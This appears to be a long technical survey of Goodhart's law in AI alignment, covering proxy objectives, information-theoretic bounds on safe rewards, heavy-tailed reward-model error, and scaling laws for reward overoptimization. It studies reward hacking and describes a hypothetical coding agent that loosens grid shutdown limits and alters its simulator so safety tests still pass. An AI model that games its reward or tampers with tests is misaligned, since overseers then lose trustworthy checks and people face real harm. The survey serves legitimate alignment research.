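Armstrong prefers an objective like the minimum because he thinks human value is fragile. This protection lowers the five attributes that people certainly value from 14.1 to 1. If 40 of the candidates take 40 times the resources to raise, every attribute falls to about 0.6, because people almost certainly value at least one of those 40 and the AI has to raise them all.

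Hedging between candidate objectives makes more sense when returns diminish. In *When Goodharting is optimal* (2019), Armstrong imagines a robot that earns a reward for each turn it spends on one of two squares but isn't sure which square counts. It should stay on the likelier square if every turn is worth the same, but keep going back to both if returns diminish even slightly. Armstrong adds that for hedging to work, the candidates must include the correct objective, the AI must not give it an unfairly low probability, and all the candidates must be measured on comparable scales. He thinks the probability condition is the hardest to meet, because learning systems tend to favour simple candidates and human values are complicated.

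Vaguely suspecting that its proxy is wrong helps an AI much less than having a list of candidate objectives. In *All I know is Goodhart* (2019), Armstrong shows that an AI should change what it maximizes even if all it knows is that fully optimizing the proxy is worse than some default. A reader replied that this knowledge doesn't tell the AI when to stop. In their example, true utility rises from 22 to 30 as the AI uses spare resources, then falls to 20 as it takes resources from a more valuable attribute that the proxy omits. If the omitted attribute were less valuable than the included one, the AI should never stop.

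Abram Demski questioned the whole approach in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019). An average of many slightly wrong objectives is still slightly wrong, so he saw no clear reason why optimizing it hard would be safe. Suppose an AI gives equal probability to ten candidate objectives, one of them correct. It would prefer an outcome that scores 1 on the nine wrong candidates and 0 on the correct one, for an average of 0.9, to an outcome that scores 0.85 on all ten. It would then sacrifice everything people value.

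Armstrong answered that this can happen if true utility is roughly proportional to resources, but is much less likely if losing any key attribute greatly reduces utility. If returns diminish strongly, the balanced outcome might score 0.95 on every candidate, and the AI would choose it.

This answer still depends on having the right candidate on the list. Armstrong hopes to guarantee this by generating the list with a process that defines what counts as a human preference. Demski doubts that people have an exact utility function, in which case no candidate would be completely right. Armstrong's example also assumes that people want more of every attribute they care about. If an AI doesn't know whether people want more of something or less, increasing it as a precaution could do harm.

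## How much information would a safe objective need?

Armstrong's remedy works only if the AI's list of candidates includes the right objective, and designers have to put it there. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study how much information designers would have to give the AI. They measure how close a proxy is to the true reward by how much information the proxy carries about that reward, and they prove that under certain conditions a safe proxy must carry a great deal. The minimum depends heavily on the assumptions, and under moderate ones it would be small enough to send as an email attachment.

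Their result covers consequentialist objectives, which score an AI only on outcomes. A deontological objective scores the AI's actions directly, as when developers train a model to imitate what people do. Consequentialist objectives are attractive because a designer can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one, but this leaves the method to the AI, which is risky.

### Closeness in bits

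Mutual information measures how much knowing the proxy reduces uncertainty about the true reward, on average, in bits. Suppose one of eight outcomes is good, and each is equally likely to be the good one. A proxy that identifies the good outcome carries three bits, a proxy that narrows it down to four outcomes carries one, and an unrelated proxy carries none.

If a proxy such as a reward model learns about people's preferences only from a k-bit message, its mutual information with those preferences is at most k bits. A person's choice between two answers supplies at most one bit, so a proxy that learns only from such choices needs at least a million of them to contain a million bits of information about preferences.

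A proxy can carry many bits of information about human values and still be unsafe. Cross and colleagues describe a railway junction with four possible settings and a proxy that matches human values on three of them but gives a perfect score to the fourth, in which two trains collide. They prove that in a finite world where people rate some states above others but none as perfect, a proxy that is wrong about a single state can lead to the worst outcome. In a world with a million states, such a proxy could carry nearly all the information about the true reward. A minimum number of bits may therefore be necessary for safety, but it isn't sufficient.

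### Two kinds of ignorance

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baselines. The first is an uninformed policy, which reflects no information about the environment or the true reward. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by a neural network with random settings would fall over and lie there. They call the best average true reward from such a policy the contemporary value, because they think of it as the value of the world before anyone deploys an AI.

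The second baseline is an agent that knows its environment perfectly but optimizes an uninformed reward, such as an untrained reward model. A superintelligent robot would rearrange the world to suit that reward and might make it unrecognizable. The primordial value is the best average true reward from doing this. In both baselines the designers have told the AI nothing about what they want, and the second is far worse only because the agent is competent.

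The safety threshold lies between the two baselines, and any performance below it counts as catastrophic. An agent that deliberately minimized the true reward would score even lower than the primordial value.

One example in the paper is a coding agent that maintains a power grid's software. If it acted at random, it would struggle to get a single change accepted. But a competent agent rewarded for few outages and for passing simulated safety tests could loosen the limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so the tests still passed. Engineers couldn't rule out every such trick beforehand.

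### The bound

In this model, an outcome is a whole history, such as every message and log the grid software will ever produce. Its attainability is the best chance an agent that knows the environment would have of bringing it about, averaged over the environments the designers consider possible. An exact history depends on the weather, customers and much else, so its attainability is usually tiny.

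Theorem 1 states that a proxy on which a perfect optimizer performs at or above the safety threshold must satisfy:

bits in the proxy ≥ (1 / attainability) × KL(threshold ‖ low baseline)

The attainability here is that of the most attainable outcome. The KL factor is the divergence between two biased coins whose probabilities of landing heads are the threshold and the low baseline. The low baseline is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward that results from optimizing an uninformed reward. The added half standard deviation allows for negative rewards.

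The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent and follow the same distribution. It also assumes that knowing what an agent could bring about reveals nothing about which outcomes are good.

With a threshold of 0.5 and a low baseline of 0.01, the KL factor is:

0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99) ≈ 2.33 bits

If the attainability is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.33 million bits. That is about 290 kilobytes, the size of a short novel in plain text. Raising the threshold to 0.9 increases the minimum to 5.5 million bits. A large company could collect either number of comparisons.

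### Why the bound holds

Marklund and colleagues explain the result with a simple case. Every outcome is either safe, with a reward of 1, or unsafe, with a reward of 0. To put numbers on their symbols, suppose each outcome is safe with probability 0.01 and attainable with probability one in a million, all independently. Each policy leads to one definite outcome, and a random policy is more likely to be safe than a random outcome. The proof then takes five steps:

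1. Sort the outcomes at random into a million groups and draw one group by lot. Only the outcomes in that group are attainable, which gives every outcome its one-in-a-million chance.
2. The designers fix the proxy before the draw. The proxy ranks one outcome highest in each group, and the agent produces that outcome if its group is drawn. The agent's average reward is therefore the share of groups in which the top-ranked outcome is safe.
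3. If the proxy carries no information about a group, the top-ranked outcome there is safe with probability 0.01. Raising this to 0.5 takes at least 2.33 bits about that group's rewards.
4. Rewards in different groups are independent, so information about one group doesn't help with another, and the bits add up.
5. Concentrating on some groups saves nothing. Making the top outcome certainly safe in half the groups takes 6.64 bits for each of them, or 3.32 per group overall, for about the same average reward. Treating all groups equally is cheapest, so the total is at least a million times 2.33 bits.

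The designers don't know which group the agent will need, so they have to prepare all of them.

### From millions of bits to exabytes

The paper's own estimate is far larger than 290 kilobytes because it assumes that safe outcomes are much rarer. The table uses the formula for the simple case with a threshold of 0.5.

| Chance that a random outcome is safe | Bits to pick out a safe outcome | KL factor (bits) | Minimum if attainability is 1 in a million | Minimum if attainability is 1 in a billion |
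|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6.6 | 2.3 | 290 kilobytes | 290 megabytes |
| 1 in a million | 20 | 9.0 | 1.1 megabytes | 1.1 gigabytes |
| 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | 1,000 | 499 | 62 megabytes | 62 gigabytes |
| 1 in 2 to the power of 8 trillion | 8 trillion (one terabyte) | 4 trillion | 500,000 terabytes | 500 million terabytes |

The KL factor grows with the logarithm of the rarity of safe outcomes, so it rises only about fourfold from the first row to the second, where safe outcomes are 10,000 times rarer. Marklund and colleagues reach a prohibitive total by assuming that specifying one outcome of the coding agent's work takes terabytes and that the contingency plan needs millions or billions of outcomes.

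But describing one outcome in full takes far more information than picking out some safe outcome. The logs of a year may fill a terabyte, while whether that year was safe may depend on a fairly small number of facts about the grid. If 1,000 yes-or-no facts must all come out right, picking out a safe outcome takes 1,000 bits however long the logs are, as in the third row. The last row applies only if nearly every bit of the history has to be right.

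The number of bits needed also has a limit, because a proxy can't contain more information about the true reward than the true reward itself does. If the true reward were a weighted sum of 10,000 features that an AI could already recognize, with 32 bits for each weight, 320,000 bits would specify it exactly. A rough record of a human brain's connections, at about 100 trillion synapses and a few bits each, would take tens of terabytes. The true reward in the model is one designer's preferences, so it is hard to see how specifying it could take 500,000 terabytes. The theorem avoids this limit by treating the rewards as independent, since an unlimited list of independent rewards has no shorter description than the list itself.

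### Grouping similar outcomes

Marklund and colleagues accept that independence is a limitation, because an AI that learns about one outcome then learns nothing about any other. Reward models depend on generalizing from labelled answers to unlabelled ones. Theorem 2 therefore divides the outcomes into known groups of similar ones. Outcomes in the same group have the same true reward, and rewards are independent between groups. The bound has the same form, but attainability is now the chance that a capable agent can bring about any outcome in a given group.

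They argue that this helps little. They suppose that, in a deterministic environment, either all the outcomes in a group of similar ones are attainable or none are. A group is then exactly as hard to reach as any one of its members, and the multiplier stays in the millions or billions.

The minimum depends heavily on this supposition. If a group contains a million outcomes, each attainable one time in a million but independently of the others, there is a 63% chance that at least one is attainable, and the minimum falls from 2.33 million bits to fewer than four. In the power grid example, a good agent could probably produce some year without a major blackout, even though no agent could reliably produce one exact year of logs.

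However, some years without a major blackout could involve reduced safety margins or falsified tests, so these outcomes don't all have the same true reward. Groups of outcomes with truly equal value may have to be narrow, and narrow groups are harder to reach. The theorem also takes the grouping as given, so the bound doesn't count the information about people needed to know which outcomes they regard as alike.

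The strength of generalization is partly an empirical matter. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) adapts a similar model into a scaling law for learned proxies, with a parameter for how well comparisons carry over between prompts.

### Information people have already supplied

Comparisons are rarely a reward model's only source of information, because developers usually build reward models from language models already trained on an enormous amount of human writing. Marklund and colleagues don't estimate how much that writing contributes, but their model defines the message to the AI as including everything through which the true reward affects the proxy, so informative text would be part of the message.

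Suppose the training text takes up 50 terabytes and one part in a million of it is usable information about what the designer values. That would be 50 megabytes, or 400 million bits, which is more than 170 times the 2.33-million-bit minimum in the example but just short of the 62 megabytes in the table's third row. The last row would require 10,000 times as much information as the entire 50 terabytes could hold. Whether text supplies enough therefore depends mainly on how rare safe outcomes are and how well values generalize.

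As with Grace's learned faces, though, a model can learn what people value without its objective reflecting that knowledge. A few thousand comparisons might select the model's concept of honesty or a similar one, such as sounding honest.

The world also carries information about people's preferences. As Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) explain in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, people have shaped their surroundings to suit themselves and continue to do so, and evolution has fitted their needs to the planet, which is why they want the oxygen that the air contains. This weakens the assumption that what an agent can bring about reveals nothing about what is good. Most worlds a weak agent could produce would still have oxygen. The assumption is more plausible for an agent powerful enough to remake the atmosphere.

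In the same paper, the three researchers replace a baseline they had used before, the value of a fully competent agent pursuing an unrelated goal. They now call it "problematic" because it depends on what such an agent would be likely to achieve, which isn't obvious. The replacement is what they call the orthogonal value, the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with human preferences and has the shortest possible description as a computer program. Their upper baseline becomes the value of deploying no agent.

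In the video game Minecraft, where players build with blocks, a very short program can fill the world with random blocks or with nothing but air. Either would wipe out a city that someone spent years building, but neither would be likely to produce the city the builder most hates. The new definition measures how much an AI undoes of what people have built up. In a small grid example, the value with no agent is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so an AI that achieves 3.9 has gone halfway to catastrophe. A robot that breaks a vase has gone only a very small part of the way.

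This improves the definition of catastrophe, but showing that capable agents with imperfect objectives reach catastrophe still depends on a result like Theorem 1, with its assumptions about how rewards relate to each other.

### Changing the objective or judging actions

Theorem 1 applies to an objective that designers fix before the agent learns about its environment. In the simple case, the objective needs so much information because it must prepare for a million groups, although the agent will need only one. If the designers could wait until that group was drawn, they would have to find a safe outcome only there. When one outcome in 100 is safe, identifying the first safe one on the group's list takes about eight bits on average.

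Marklund and colleagues propose learning preferences continually for this reason. People could give feedback as they watch the agent, and the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of and learn what people want from its surroundings. As with any correction, any reduction in the information needed depends on people recognizing a safe outcome in time and on the agent accepting the update.

Objectives that judge actions also fall outside the theorem. In this model, even an agent with zero bits of information can be harmless, because an uninformed policy achieves the contemporary value. A safe objective needs a large number of bits when a perfect optimizer is free to choose whatever outcome scores best. Carlsmith's proposal for motives that concern actions is one attempt to avoid that requirement.

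The distinction between the two kinds of objective is less sharp than it looks. If the logs record what an agent did, a score based on the logs can penalize tampering with the simulator. One group of outcomes might then be those in which the agent made no forbidden change, which it could achieve nearly every time by doing nothing. Since the theorem's minimum depends on how reliably the agent can achieve the easiest group, the minimum would fall to a few bits. The theorem would then no longer rule out that a few bits are enough, though this wouldn't prove that they are, and the outcomes in such a group wouldn't all be equally good.

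### Goldilocks' Law

The last major assumption is a perfect optimizer, which knows its environment completely and always finds the policy with the highest expected proxy score. Developers usually train a model for a limited time and then deploy it with fixed settings. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that such a system isn't explicitly optimizing an objective once deployed, though some people worry that it might behave as if it were. They leave open when such a system would be safe. Their claim to cover any objective that present-day methods produce therefore describes what would happen if a perfect optimizer pursued that objective.

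They also propose limiting capability, and they support this with Theorem 3, Goldilocks' Law. The agent starts from a random choice among the best uninformed policies and maximizes λ times the expected proxy score minus the KL divergence from that starting point. A larger λ here means more pressure, the reverse of the earlier table. If there is some chance that these policies differ in true value, then however few bits the designers are willing to send, some proxy within that limit and some positive λ give a better result on average than the contemporary value.

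The proof uses a proxy made of a small multiple of the true reward plus random noise. Shrinking the multiple brings the proxy's information about the true reward arbitrarily close to zero. As the optimization pressure λ rises from zero, the average true value initially rises at a rate equal to the multiple times the variance in true value among the starting policies. Both factors are positive, so a little pressure must raise the average true value.

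For example, suppose one of two starting policies has a true reward of 1 and the other 0, and the designers don't know which is which. Choosing at random gives an average true reward of 0.5. If the proxy is 0.1 times the true reward plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, it provides less than 0.004 bits of information about which policy is better. With λ at 0.1, using this proxy raises the average to about 0.5025.

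The theorem guarantees only that tiny improvement, and it shows only that a suitable proxy exists. The noise in the proof is unrelated to the true reward, whereas a real reward model may systematically favour something harmful, such as flattery. If the proxy and the true value are negatively correlated among the starting policies, even the first bit of optimisation pressure makes things worse.

Developers who stop training early or keep a model close to its pretrained version start from a policy that is much more useful than a random one but also competent enough to do harm. They cannot use the theorem to find the right λ without measuring the true reward.

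## Does the size of the error matter, or its extremes?

How strongly developers can safely optimize a proxy depends on its errors on the outputs it scores highest. Average error is a poor guide to these, because two proxies with the same average error can differ greatly in how often they make very large errors.

An output's proxy score can be written as U = V + X, where V is its true value and X is the error. The error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows (formally, if eᵗˣ · P(X > x) grows without limit for every positive t). Otherwise it is light-tailed. Normally distributed error is light-tailed, while error that follows Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve with thicker ends, is heavy-tailed. When both are scaled to the same standard deviation, 2.3% of normal errors and 2.0% of Student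 errors lie more than two standard deviations above the average. But a Student error lies more than ten standard deviations above the average about once in 4,800 draws, and a normal error about once in 10²³.

Suppose V is normal, X is independent of V, and both have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The table gives the average true value of outputs with a given score.

| Proxy score U | Average V, normal error | Average V, heavy-tailed error |
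|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.51 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.34 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.20 |

Both proxies have a correlation of about 0.71 with the true value. Up to a score of 3, the proxy with heavy-tailed error is at least as good, because most of its errors are smaller. Above 3, the results diverge. An output that scores 10 under normal error probably has a very high true value and a large error. With heavy-tailed error, the same output is probably ordinary, because an error near 10 is much more common than a true value near 5.

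### How a heavy tail defeats a KL penalty

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked whether a KL penalty protects against such errors. Their Theorem 1 says that any heavy-tailed distribution can be changed into one with an average as high as anyone likes, at a KL divergence as close to zero as anyone likes. The construction has three steps:

1. Choose a high threshold t.
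2. Raise the total probability of values above t to c/t, for some constant c, and keep their relative probabilities the same.
3. Scale down the probability of everything else to make room.

The values above t now contribute more than c to the average, since each exceeds t and they occur c/t of the time. The divergence is roughly (c/t) · ln( (c/t) / P(X > t) ). With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence falls towards zero as t rises. For the Student error above and c = 10, the numbers are:

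| Threshold t | Original chance of exceeding t | New chance | Average error | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 in 10 million | 10% | 15 | 1.21 |
| 1,000 | 2 in 10 billion | 1% | 15 | 0.17 |
| 10,000 | 2 in 10 trillion | 0.1% | 15 | 0.02 |

The average is 15 instead of 10 because Student errors above t average about 1.5t. A larger c raises the average further, and a higher threshold then brings the divergence back down. With normal error, by contrast, raising the average by 15 standard deviations requires a divergence of at least 112.5 nats, and a divergence of 0.02 nats can raise it by at most a fifth of a standard deviation.

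Theorem 3 extends this to language models. The reward depends only on the finished text, and for any distribution over texts, some policy produces it. So some policy answers as the base policy does 99.9% of the time and otherwise produces a text with an extremely high score. If true value is light-tailed, a policy this close to the base policy can barely increase it. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, where proxy reward grows without limit while KL divergence from the base policy stays near zero and true value does not increase. A quantilizer could not do this, because the policy in the last row makes the highest-scoring texts about five billion times more likely.

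The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may never find one. If developers subtract a fixed multiple of the divergence from the reward, Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence will both keep growing, possibly along with true value. They worry more about training that holds the divergence at a target. The policy can then raise its average score by making its rare exploits more extreme, but to keep the divergence at the target, it has to exploit less often or let the quality of its other answers fall. Once the average score is large, letting quality fall lowers the score less than exploiting less often, so they think true value would probably end up near its starting level.

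Limiting the reward to a fixed range prevents the problem but may introduce another error. Trading profits are themselves heavy-tailed, so capping a trading agent's reward would remove its incentive to seek the largest gains or avoid the largest losses.

### Why light-tailed, independent error does less harm

Theorem 4 gives the favourable case. If V and X are light-tailed and independent, and V has no upper limit, the average true value grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens.

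The formula from the example with three outputs explains this. The best policy multiplies each output's probability by exp(U/λ), which equals exp(V/λ) · exp(X/λ). When V and X are independent, the second factor has no effect on how V is distributed. True value therefore rises exactly as it would if developers had optimized V itself with the same λ. In the normal example, setting λ to 0.5 raises the average true value to 2 at a cost of 4 nats, half of which goes on raising the error. (The argument needs exp(X/λ) to have a finite average. Normal error always meets this condition, but exponential error meets it only while λ is large enough.)

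Kwa and colleagues found the same division when they replaced the penalty with a threshold and chose at random among outputs that score above it. As the threshold rises, the average true value returns to its original level if the error has a tail sufficiently heavier than V's. It grows without limit if the error is independent of V and has a light enough tail.

Other guarantees for KL-penalized training also depend on light tails. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves regret bounds for imperfect reward models, but it assumes light-tailed noise and leaves heavy tails to future work.

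### Weak, strong and benign forms of Goodhart's law

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, by El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi and Lê-Nguyên Hoang, examines the correlation between proxy score and true value only among the outputs with the highest proxy scores. In the weak form of Goodhart's law, this correlation falls to zero and further optimization is useless, while in the strong form it turns negative and further optimization does harm.

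Which form applies depends on how far errors overshoot. Suppose true values lie between 0 and 1, and consider only outputs that score above 3. A worthless output needs an error of at least 3 to qualify, and a perfect one needs an error of at least 2. There are three cases:

- Exponential errors overshoot by the same average amount however large they have to be. Worthless and perfect outputs therefore have the same average score, and the score reveals nothing more about true value. This is the weak form.
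- Power-law errors, whose probability falls as a power of their size, overshoot in proportion to what they need. If the density falls as x⁻⁵, they overshoot by a third on average. Worthless outputs then average a score of 4 and perfect ones 3.67, so a higher score is a bad sign. This is the strong form.
- Normal errors overshoot less the larger they have to be, so the correlation stays positive, though it slowly approaches zero.

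If the error is independent of true value, then even in the strong form, true value rises, peaks and falls back, but not below its starting average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also show that a heavy-tailed error does little harm if true value has an even heavier tail, because the highest scores then come mostly from outputs with high true value.

In their bad cases, the reversal can begin early. They estimate that with a correlation of 0.9 between proxy and goal, selecting a group smaller than the top 49% may be counterproductive. Safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

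*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, by Adrien Majka and El-Mhamdi, adds the benign form, in which the correlation among top scores fades but true value still rises to its maximum, as in the normal case. The paper uses "strong" for optimization that drives true value to its minimum, which is worse than the outcome called "strong" in the 2024 paper.

### When the error depends on the true value

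Most of these results assume that an output's error has nothing to do with how good the output is. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop that assumption. For normal V and X with variances a and b and covariance c, the average true value of outputs that score above a high threshold m is about:

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c) · m

With a = 1, b = 0.25 and m = 10, this gives 8 if the two are independent, 7.1 if c = 0.25, and 10 if c = −0.25. As long as V varies more than X, dependence affects how fast improvement happens, but not whether it happens.

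Their second example is much less reassuring. True value follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1, and the error follows a power law. The two are linked so that a large error is likely only when true value is close to zero. If the error's density falls as x⁻³ and its minimum is 1, outputs that score above 10 have an average true value of about 0.01. If the density falls as x⁻⁵, a much lighter tail, the average is about 0.0001. The lighter tail gives the worse result because, under this link, an error of a given size goes with an even smaller true value. A developer who knew only the two tails would therefore have ranked these proxies in the wrong order.

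El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already constructed an extreme case in which the error depends on the true value. The error has an average of zero and the same variance at every level of true value, but a thicker tail at lower levels. Optimizing the proxy then drives the average true value towards minus infinity. A developer who checked only the error's average and variance would not notice the problem.

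Kwa and colleagues give a simpler counterexample, in which every error is light-tailed. True value is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exact for outputs whose true value lies outside the range from −1 to 1. Inside that range, it makes normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. The chance that an output's true value is above 10 is about 8 in 10²⁴. The chance that an output's true value is between −1 and 1 but error raises its score above 10 is about 4 in 10 million. Almost every output that scores above 10 therefore has a true value between −1 and 1.

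True value approaches 1 in the limit, because the ordinary outputs closest to 1 need the smallest errors. This contradicts Kwa and colleagues, who say that true value falls back to zero, which would remove the whole gain. Even so, true value cannot exceed the ordinary range, whereas with independent normal error it would have grown without limit.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives a general rule that covers the case of no gain. It studies best-of-N selection, which draws N outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Suppose true values are bounded and the error is normal, with a spread that depends on true value. As N grows, the selected output's true value approaches the level where the spread is greatest. Selection therefore ends up gaining nothing if the spread is greatest for average outputs, and doing worse than random choice if it is greatest for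 bad ones. The second case seems plausible for a reward model that scores sensible answers consistently but nonsense erratically. In one simulation where selection backfired, the proxy had a ranking accuracy of 82.8%.

Dependence can also arise because a system changes the people it serves. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender whose designers underestimated how addictive its content was. They compared 100,000 versions of the algorithm using a measure that correlated 0.8 with users' real satisfaction. The version with the best measured score had a true score of 986, while the highest true score among the versions was 56,539.

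### What measurements of reward models show

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha, both now old and small. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the units of text that language models process), and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. Pythia's scores and Starling's scores on the written texts looked roughly normally distributed, but Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

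They also searched for the token sequences that Starling would score highest. The best one scored about 1.9 points above the chat model's average, but the chat model was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the chat model and raise the average score by only about 0.02 points, which is far less gain per nat than in Theorem 1.

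These results don't explain why true reward eventually fell in OpenAI's experiments on overoptimization, published in 2022. If the error were light-tailed and independent of true value, stronger optimization should have kept improving the results. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the error was not independent, because the features that earn undeserved reward also make answers worse. The earlier example with three outputs has the same kind of dependence. No error exceeded 0.28, so there was no heavy tail, but the worst answer was overestimated the most. Kwa and colleagues also allow that a better search might have found extreme scores in the open models, or that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier tails.

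Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) give some support to both kinds of explanation. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, they report that widely used open reward models still often look light-tailed on familiar prompts. They created heavy tails by raising a small reward model's scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power and keeping the sign, which leaves the ranking of every pair of answers unchanged. They then trained a model on these scores with a KL penalty and judged its answers with a stronger reward model, whose scores rose at first and then collapsed.

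Best-of-N selection would not have been affected, because it uses only the ranking. Extreme scores affect a KL-penalized policy because its training objective weighs their size against the penalty. The higher powers also make large scores count for more against an unchanged penalty, so greater optimization pressure may explain part of the collapse.

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues left the scores unaltered and trained a model to send tokens directly to a reward model, a method known to find nonsense that earns very high scores. Under a KL penalty, the upper tail of the scores became heavier than a normal distribution's, and a separate reward model's ratings rose and then fell. Penalties that react more strongly to large changes in probability reduced both effects. A reward model's scores can therefore look light-tailed on ordinary text and still become extreme once a policy learns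 to exploit the model. Kwa and colleagues' tests of ordinary samples could not have ruled this out, and their search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences.

"Heavy-tailed" has more than one meaning in this research. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) estimated the tails of reward scores for 500 prompts and found that they ranged from light to heavy. But they scaled the scores to lie between 0 and 1 and called a tail heavy when many answers scored close to the maximum, so their estimates do not show whether rare, enormous errors occur.

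Gui and colleagues have the most direct evidence, because they compared answers' scores with whether the answers were correct. They tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 answers to each prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top eighth of answers by score were correct more often than average. The six exceptions all involved writing code. For a Starling 7B model, from the same family as the one Kwa and colleagues tested, choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs instead of a random one lowered the share of correct programs by 16.5 percentage points.

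The spread of the top scores was worse than guessing at predicting where a limit on N would improve results, with 0.36 on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect prediction gets 1. The correctness of the top-scoring answers got 0.98. This fits the explanation that the relation between error and true value matters more than the shape of the score distribution. But ordinary ranking accuracy did almost as well, at 0.97. Among these reward models, the ones with bad extremes were mostly the ones that ranked answers poorly overall, although average quality can mislead in theory.

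All of these measurements are of single answers, mostly from fairly small models. We can infer little from them about agents that act over many steps, where feedback loops and financial returns are more likely to produce extreme values.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) are much more pessimistic in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. They argue that nobody can write down the true goal, so nobody can know the tail of the error in advance. They conclude that the strong form is a plausible default for general-purpose AI under continued optimization, and they want a limit on how far developers optimize such systems. The claim that nobody can write down the true goal is too strong for tasks where people can check answers, as the coding results show. Uncertainty about the tail also doesn't make the worst case the most likely, especially since the outcome depends on how error and true value are linked.

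The argument that extremes matter is stronger when optimization goes beyond what people have tested. Gui and colleagues prove that a fault confined to the top 1 in 10,000 outputs has almost no effect on best-of-N selection until N approaches 10,000. In one of their simulations, the error follows a heavy-tailed Student distribution with 30 degrees of freedom. Such an error must eventually bring true value back to its starting average as N grows, but the results were still improving at 512 samples, the most they tried.

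## How fast true reward falls as a learned proxy is optimized

Developers cannot tell from theory alone whether a real reward model's errors will make true reward fall, or how soon. Finding out requires measuring the true quality of answers at every level of optimization pressure, which is expensive with human raters. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI avoided this expense by using a large reward model instead. Most later measurements have followed the approach of their paper, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, though its models are tiny by present standards.

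### A gold reward model

The gold reward model stands in for the raters, and its scores count as the true reward. Gao and colleagues used a gold model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to mark the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. Then they optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and recorded the proxy and gold scores throughout.

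"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" optimizes against the proxy with reinforcement learning, which changes the policy, and with best-of-N selection, which leaves the policy unchanged and keeps the answer the proxy scores highest out of N. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest among the first 10 answers. Among the first 100, its top-scoring answer was about a tornado, and the gold model scored that answer far lower than "A sponge".

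Best-of-N makes an answer that outscores a share u of all answers N · uᴺ⁻¹ times likelier. Averaging the logarithm of this factor gives the divergence from the base policy:

KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

For N = 1,000, this is 6.91 − 1.00, or about 5.9 nats. For N = 60,000, the largest value Gao and colleagues tried, it is 10. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that the formula gives only an upper limit on the KL divergence. In the earlier example with three outputs, always giving the worst answer produces a divergence of only 3.9 nats, so no value of N can produce more, although the formula keeps rising. The formula is nearly exact when the policy has a vast number of possible answers and each is rare.

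### Two fitted laws

Gao and colleagues found that, for each method, a simple curve fitted the gain as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence. The gain is the average gold score minus the base policy's average, measured in standard deviations of the gold score.

| Method | Gain in gold score | d at the peak | Gain at the peak | d where the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | d(a − b · d) | a/2b | a²/4b | a/b |
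| Reinforcement learning | d(a − b · ln d) | exp(a/b − 1) | b · exp(a/b − 1) | exp(a/b) |

The coefficient a governs how fast the gold score rises at first, and b how strongly the proxy's errors pull it back. To find each peak, set the slope of the curve to zero. For best-of-N the slope is a − 2b · d, which is zero at d = a/2b. For reinforcement learning it is a − b · ln d − b, which is zero when ln d = a/b − 1. Putting these distances back into the laws gives the heights. (One caption in the paper labels a/2b as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

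Best-of-N needs a very large number of samples to lose its gain in true reward. With invented coefficients of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which is 6.25 nats or about 1,400 samples. It disappears at d = 5, or 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion samples. Reinforcement learning isn't slowed in this way. Without a KL penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. If a = 3b for reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at about 55 nats and is gone at about 400.

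KL divergence grows so differently under the two methods that their KL figures are not comparable. Their gold scores were much more alike when compared at the same proxy score, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. Policy changes unrelated to reward can add KL without affecting either score, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL.

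Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-N law using data from up to 1,000 samples, and it still held when they tested it at up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning law can't hold very close to the base policy, because its slope there is infinite.

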